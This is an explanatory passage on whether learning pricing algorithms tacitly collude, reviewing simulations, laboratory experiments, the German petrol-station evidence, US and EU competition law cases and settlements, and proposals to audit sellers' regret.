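A firm earns more with Exp3 whether its rival uses Exp3 or Q-learning, although both firms would be better off if both used Q-learning. At a discount factor of 0.95, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference. But after the test's roughly 84,500 rounds, the Q-learning program still explores 71 percent of the time. Exp3 can therefore profit from a rival that is still learning, which is a serious problem for a firm that trains its program in the market, but the test does not show how Exp3 would do against a program that had finished training.

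In the journal version of their paper, den Boer and colleagues add that the simulated firms use the same program with the same settings and start at the same moment. They think this much synchronisation would require an explicit cartel agreement. Firms could also end up with similar programs by buying from the same supplier, which the economist Joseph Harrington argues is common. But a shared supplier does not ensure that the firms start learning at the same time.

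People may also refuse to leave pricing to a program that colludes. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 participants in a laboratory market with two sellers, no costs and whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller if its price was 4 or less. Some participants always set prices themselves. Others could hand pricing to the program for a whole game, or could take its recommendations and override them. Everyone played five games, each with a 95 percent chance of continuing after every round.

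The program had learned win-stay-lose-shift through Q-learning, with 4 as its high price and 1 as its low price, and did not learn further during the experiment. In this small market, the learned strategy also worked with other partners, unlike the strategies in the rematching tests. A seller that undercut it by charging 3 earned 180 in that round and 30 in the next, less than the 240 earned by charging 4 in both rounds.

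Between 45 and 86 percent of participants used the program, depending on the game and on whether they could override it. More used it when they could override it, but use declined over time in both groups. In the first game, prices were highest in the group that could hand over pricing completely. By the last game, prices in both groups with access to the program were significantly lower than in the group without it. The program's strategy could sustain high prices, but Normann and colleagues attribute the lower prices to participants who overrode its recommendations or undercut rivals that used it.

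A firm can profit from using a program that learns slowly. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, analyse two firms that choose how fast their programs learn. The programs adjust the probability of charging a high price in whichever direction raises current profit, so they always end at the competitive price. But the firms also care about the profits they earn along the way. A program that cuts prices quickly gains customers at first, but it may also make the rival's program cut sooner. This happens when charging a low price instead of a high one adds more profit against a low-priced rival than against a high-priced one (P − S > T − R). Under some further conditions, both firms then choose moderate learning speeds in equilibrium. When the inequality is reversed, each firm always prefers to learn faster.

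The two-price version of the 2020 market meets the first condition, since P − S is 0.105 and T − R is 0.030. The theory weakens the assumption that firms would always replace a slow program with a faster one. It also means that customers could pay high prices for a long time even if the programs eventually compete. It does not show that firms would choose Q-learning, because the programs it covers are much simpler than Q-learning and cannot respond to past prices.

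### Other kinds of program

Timo Klein found supracompetitive prices with Q-learning in a market where two sellers take turns setting prices. Each price stays fixed for two rounds, and the other seller responds to it. Calvano and colleagues doubted this assumption because software can change prices very quickly and a temporary commitment may make coordination easier. Klein's result shows that supracompetitive prices do not require simultaneous pricing, but his programs are still Q-learners that need long training.

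Many pricing methods that companies might use are simpler than Q-learning with memory. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) studied programs that try prices and learn only from their own profits. They proved that such programs reach the Nash price, or prices close to it, under several standard kinds of demand if they rarely choose a price whose average profit so far is clearly lower than another price's. This large class of methods includes Exp3.

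In their simulations, most methods outside this class also reached competitive prices. The main exception was upper confidence bound (UCB), which always picks the price with the highest optimistic estimate of profit. Prices stayed high when all sellers used the same version of UCB. Earlier work by Hansen and co-authors suggests that such programs explore in step when their profits contain little random noise. The effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. When Bichler and colleagues mixed different methods, prices quickly fell to the Nash level. None of these programs can punish a rival, so their high prices depend on the sellers making the same experiments at the same time. Real sellers with different software and noisy sales are less likely to do that.

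More advanced programs can learn faster. Frick used soft actor-critic, a method that replaces the Q-matrix with neural networks. Each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices, and the program explores more where it is less certain. Within 50,000 rounds, some pairs in the 2020 market learned to charge high prices and punish price cuts. At one price an hour, that is still almost six years, down from 97.

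The faster programs were also less successful. Profit gains across 100 runs averaged about 30 percent and ranged from 10 to 60 percent, and a one-round price cut was unprofitable in only 36 percent of the tests. Even this figure overstates how often punishment sustained high prices. After 10,000 rounds, 41 percent of the tested price cuts were already unprofitable because prices were still close to the Nash level, where sellers have little to gain from any change. The successful runs give clearer evidence of punishment, since the rival lowered its price after a cut and then gradually returned to the earlier level. Frick also mentions another deep-learning method that reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months of hourly prices, by charging high prices unconditionally.

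Language models may avoid the long learning period. In 2024 simulations by Sara Fish and co-authors, sellers that used large language models charged supracompetitive prices. A developer trains such a model on a large body of text before any seller uses it, and the seller can describe the market and its goals in ordinary words. The model therefore does not have to learn from its own sales that a rival might respond to a price cut. This removes much of the objection about time, but the programs are no longer learning to collude without prior knowledge.

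### Comparisons with human sellers and a real market

Even a modest tendency to collude would matter if programs colluded more than the people they replaced. Tobias Werner tested this in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, using the same market and trained program as Normann and colleagues. He varied the number of sellers and how many used the program, while people set the other prices. With two sellers, prices tended to rise with the number of programs. With three, programs weakened competition when most sellers used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. Werner decided which sellers used the program, whereas Normann and colleagues let participants choose. Together, the experiments suggest that programs can raise prices above what people would achieve, but only if firms keep using them.

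The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu could not observe which stations had adopted pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set their prices, then compared profit margins before and after adoption. According to Frick, margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted the software, but did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone. This suggests that the software weakened competition between stations, because if it had only helped them understand their customers better, a station adopting it alone should also have gained.

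The evidence from the petrol stations does not show that their programs learned to collude as the simulated ones did, because the algorithms they used are unknown. The margins took about two years to rise, and Frick notes that human petrol sellers in another study took a similar time to coordinate. At one price change an hour, two years is only about 17,500 rounds, far fewer than Q-learning or Frick's faster programs needed. The stations' software may have learned more efficiently or trained on past data. It may also have followed fixed rules for responding to competitors, in which case it didn't need to learn to collude.

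## What can competition law do about it?

If the software at the German petrol stations learned to keep prices high without any contact between the owners, the owners probably broke no cartel law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts require an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of cooperation that still requires some contact between firms. Under both laws, a firm may watch its rivals' prices and respond to them on its own. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the American approach as a ban on backroom deals that is expected to lead to fair prices, but learning programs may raise prices without any such deal.

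The agreement requirement serves a practical purpose by giving courts something definite to forbid. In 1962 the legal scholar Donald Turner argued that a court can't sensibly order a seller with few rivals to ignore how they will react, since any rational seller takes this into account.

How far competition law applies depends on what the software does. In a human cartel, people agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. With a shared tool, competing sellers let the same company's software recommend or set their prices. With independent learning, each seller runs its own program, and the programs learn to set high prices without any contact between the sellers. The 2020 experiment shows only independent learning.

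Competition law is easiest to apply when people have agreed to fix prices. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors. He had written code to keep prices at the agreed level, but prosecutors could still point to an ordinary agreement between people.

### Rivals that share a pricing tool

The leading American cases concern Cendyn, a company whose software recommends room rates to casino-hotels. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), revived a lawsuit by guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels. The guests allege that the hotels continuously sent Cendyn their confidential prices and occupancy figures, knew that their competitors did the same, and accepted the recommended rates 90 percent of the time. In 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5 percent fewer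 rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them.

Lawyers call this arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Cendyn is the hub and the hotels are the spokes, but the guests must also show a "rim", meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. Similar price movements are not enough, so plaintiffs without direct evidence must add "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interests, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. The court found enough of these in the complaint. It gave weight to the shared data and to the hotels' failure to cut room rates as occupancy fell, even though a casino also loses gambling revenue when rooms are empty. The ruling only lets the case proceed, and the guests still have to prove their allegations.

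In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a similar suit against Cendyn and Las Vegas hotels, *Gibson v. Cendyn*. The Ninth and Third Circuits answered different questions, although *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, presents the Third Circuit's decision as a break from *Gibson*. On appeal, the Las Vegas plaintiffs dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another and argued only that each hotel's licence with Cendyn restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the licences left the hotels free to set their own prices. In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. According to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), courts seem to be converging on the view that claims of an agreement among users can survive only if the software pools the users' confidential data.

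Independent learning falls on the lawful side of that line, because a Q-learning program needs only its own profits and its rivals' public prices. The plus factors are also weak evidence here. The Third Circuit accepts that in a market with few sellers, a motive to conspire and a reluctance to cut prices may show only that the sellers watch each other. In an audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the average program could have earned 17.5 percent more profit, which plaintiffs could cite as a sign that such programs act against their owners' interests. A firm could reply that its program had failed to learn, which requires no agreement.

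The settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, takes a similar approach. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the allegations and terms. The department accused RealPage and several landlords of sharing confidential data and using the software to align their rents. Under the settlement, RealPage generally can't use competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It can't prevent landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

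A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's case was continuing. LivCor, one of the landlords, is also under a final consent judgment, as Mealey's reported in *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). These decrees bind only the companies that signed them. Even without that limit, the 2020 programs would comply with the data rules, because the rules allow software to use a firm's own data and public prices.

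Department officials have given similar advice to companies in general. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) summarises a September speech by Daniel Glad, who oversees the department's criminal antitrust cases. He told companies to know what data enter their pricing tools, where the results go, and whether competitors' confidential information affects prices. He also pointed out that in a criminal case the government must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

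California went somewhat further in October 2025, when it amended its antitrust law. The California Legislature's *AB 325* forbids using or supplying a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an illegal agreement to restrain trade. The term covers technology that two or more people use, as Ziser Smith explains in *AB 325 and SB 763*, and that uses competitors' data. A separate provision forbids coercing another firm to adopt the algorithm's price. The amendment also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

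AB 325 targets shared tools. According to a statement quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, the law does not affect businesses that use their own proprietary tools. It would be harder to apply if two sellers bought the same learning program and trained their copies separately. The program might count as a common pricing algorithm because both sellers use it and it reacts to competitors' prices, but plaintiffs would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

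### Tacit coordination in European law

Article 102 of the Treaty gives European law a second route, which does not depend on an agreement. It prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, and several firms can hold such a position together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), issued on 3 September, confirm that this collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination alone. The Commission expects algorithms to matter more in future, because tools from online platforms or other outside suppliers may help even dissimilar firms to coordinate, and algorithms can make rivals' behaviour easier to observe. Findings of collective dominance may therefore become more common, although the Commission acknowledges that it has rarely enforced the article on this basis.

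In principle, then, Article 102 can reach both shared tools and independent learning. To establish collective dominance through tacit coordination, the Commission considers whether:

- the firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate
- they can observe whether the others keep to it
- a credible deterrent makes departures unattractive
- competitors and customers are too weak to disrupt the coordination

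The third condition makes the dispute about punishment legally important. The Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone made a threat or carried one out, but a credible deterrent must exist. Under its original interpretation, the 2020 experiment would satisfy this condition. If prices are high only because the programs failed to discover profitable price cuts, nothing deters the firms and the condition isn't met.

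Even then, dominance is not illegal in itself. The guidelines explain how to identify abuses that exclude competitors, but the harm in the 2020 market is that customers pay high prices. Article 102 also covers excessive prices, but the guidelines set no standard for them. The Commission would not need to show that the firms intended any harm, which helps when a program chose the price. However, customers in the 2020 market paid about a fifth more than they would have under competition, and a court might not consider that excessive.

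### Should the law cover independent learning?

Calvano and colleagues wrote that their findings should "ring an alarm bell" for competition policy. Authorities tolerate tacit collusion partly because they think people rarely achieve it without communicating. If programs achieve it more easily, the same tolerance will let more harmful cases through. Calvano and colleagues accept that more research is needed to show whether the result carries over to real markets. They also see an advantage for investigators, who could subpoena a pricing program and test how it behaves.

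Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that independent learning does not violate the Sherman Act, and that the law should prohibit certain pricing programs directly. When people collude, their strategies exist only in their minds, so courts look for communication between them. A program's strategy is in its code, and investigators can read the code or enter different prices and record how the program responds. To decide which programs to ban, Harrington proposed that researchers simulate markets and look for features that appear in programs when prices are high but not when prices are competitive. They would then check whether banning those features would also rule out useful programs, such as ones that respond efficiently to changes in demand.

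Trained programs lose most of their coordination when they are paired with a new opponent, so an authority that tested one seller's program against a standard opponent could see nearly competitive prices. The authority would need every rival's program as it was when prices were high, but firms that keep updating their programs might not have saved those versions.

Other economists doubted that the law needed to change. Before the 2020 experiment, Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steven Tadelis argued that the hard part of collusion is choosing one of many possible equilibria, which usually requires communication. Ulrich Schwalbe drew a similar conclusion in 2018 from laboratory experiments and research on cooperation between algorithms. He thought authorities should use their limited resources on more pressing problems, such as abuses by large online platforms. The 2020 experiment weakens this argument because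 its programs coordinated on high prices without communicating.

If den Boer and colleagues are right that sellers would need an explicit agreement to synchronise their programs so closely, existing law may be enough, because investigators could treat the sellers as a human cartel. The argument is weaker if sellers only need to use similar programs from the same supplier, because American courts have so far not treated that alone as an agreement.

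### High prices without threats

A ban on programs that punish price cuts would miss high prices that don't depend on punishment. In the simulations by Asker and colleagues, for example, short-sighted programs kept prices high because they rarely corrected old estimates for lower prices. The forced-deviation test would not identify a violation, because a program may lower its price after any disturbance, and a seller that matches a rival's discount to keep its customers is often just competing.

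*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, a 2024 paper by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and co-authors, challenges the view that such prices are only a temporary problem because a seller with a better program would undercut its rivals. In its model, one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, such as Exp3, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The rival knows this and chooses its own pricing method to earn as much as possible. Near-monopoly prices can follow even if the rival ignores the first seller's prices and so cannot punish price cuts.

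A simple market shows how this can happen. One customer arrives each round, buys from the cheaper seller, and will pay up to 1. Costs are zero, so ordinary competition would push the price towards 0. The rival draws its price at random from a fixed distribution, with

$$\Pr(\text{rival's price}>p)=\frac{1}{e\,p}\qquad\text{for}\quad \frac{1}{e}\le p<1,$$

and charges exactly 1 in the remaining 1/e, or 37 percent, of rounds. If the learning seller charges p, it sells with probability 1/(ep) and earns 1/e per round on average, whichever price in this range it chooses. The rival can then adjust the distribution very slightly so that a price just below 1 earns the most.

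The learning seller settles just below 1. It makes the sale when the rival charges 1, and the rival makes the sale in all other rounds, at various lower prices. Each earns about 0.37 per round, and customers pay 0.74 on average. The learning seller adjusts its price based on its own profits, and the rival never reacts to anything. Bichler and colleagues proved that methods such as Exp3 reach roughly the Nash price when all sellers use them, so the high price here comes from the rival's different method.

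### Auditing profits instead of strategies

Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed in 2024 that regulators examine a seller's results instead of looking for threats. Their audit measures regret, the extra profit a seller could have earned by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed as they were. For each price a that the seller charged, the auditor takes all the rounds with that price and finds the alternative price b that would have earned the most in those rounds. The average gain from all these changes is the calibrated regret:

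$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_a \max_b \sum_{t:\,p_t=a}\bigl[\pi_t(b)-\pi_t(a)\bigr]$$

T is the number of rounds, p_t is the price the seller charged in round t, and π_t(b) is the profit it would have earned in that round by charging b. A seller passes if its calibrated regret is close to zero. The auditor groups rounds by price because a seller may have good reason to charge more in some rounds, for example if it knows that demand will be high.

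In the 2020 market, two sellers that both charge 1.78 earn about 0.323 each per round. The demand formula implies that either could have earned about 0.355 by charging 1.60 while the other stayed at 1.78. Each seller's regret is therefore about 0.032 per round, or 10 percent of its profit, and both fail the audit. When both charge the Nash price, regret is zero by definition. The audit result is the same whether the sellers avoid price cuts because they expect punishment or because their programs never discovered the better price, so it doesn't require settling the dispute about what the 2020 programs learned.

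The test also works in the example without threats. The learning seller passes, but its rival fails by a wide margin. The rival earns 0.37 per round and could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less than the learning seller. If both sellers had to pass the test, this outcome would not be possible.

The auditor's main practical problem is to estimate profits at prices the seller did not charge. Under the original proposal, a program must give every price some chance of being chosen and record those chances. If it charges a price in only 1 percent of rounds, the auditor gives each of those rounds a hundred times as much weight. Rare prices make the estimate less precise, so the auditor needs more data. The 2020 programs could not have met this requirement after they settled, because by then they had almost stopped exploring. In a 2025 follow-up, Hartline, Chang Wang and Zhang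 relaxed the requirement by having the auditor calculate the highest regret consistent with the available data. A seller with too little data to show that its regret is low will fail the audit.

Sellers could also pass the audit by exaggerating their costs. In the 2020 market, where the true unit cost is 1, a seller charging 1.78 could claim a cost of about 1.35, which would make 1.78 its best price. Hartline and co-authors therefore suggest that regulators limit the costs a seller may claim to a reasonable range for its industry. Honest sellers could fail the audit, because a program that is still learning or that charges too little can also have high regret. A failed audit shows that a seller could have priced more profitably against its rivals' actual prices. That is not an offence under current cartel law, so legislators would have to create a new rule before authorities could penalise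 it.
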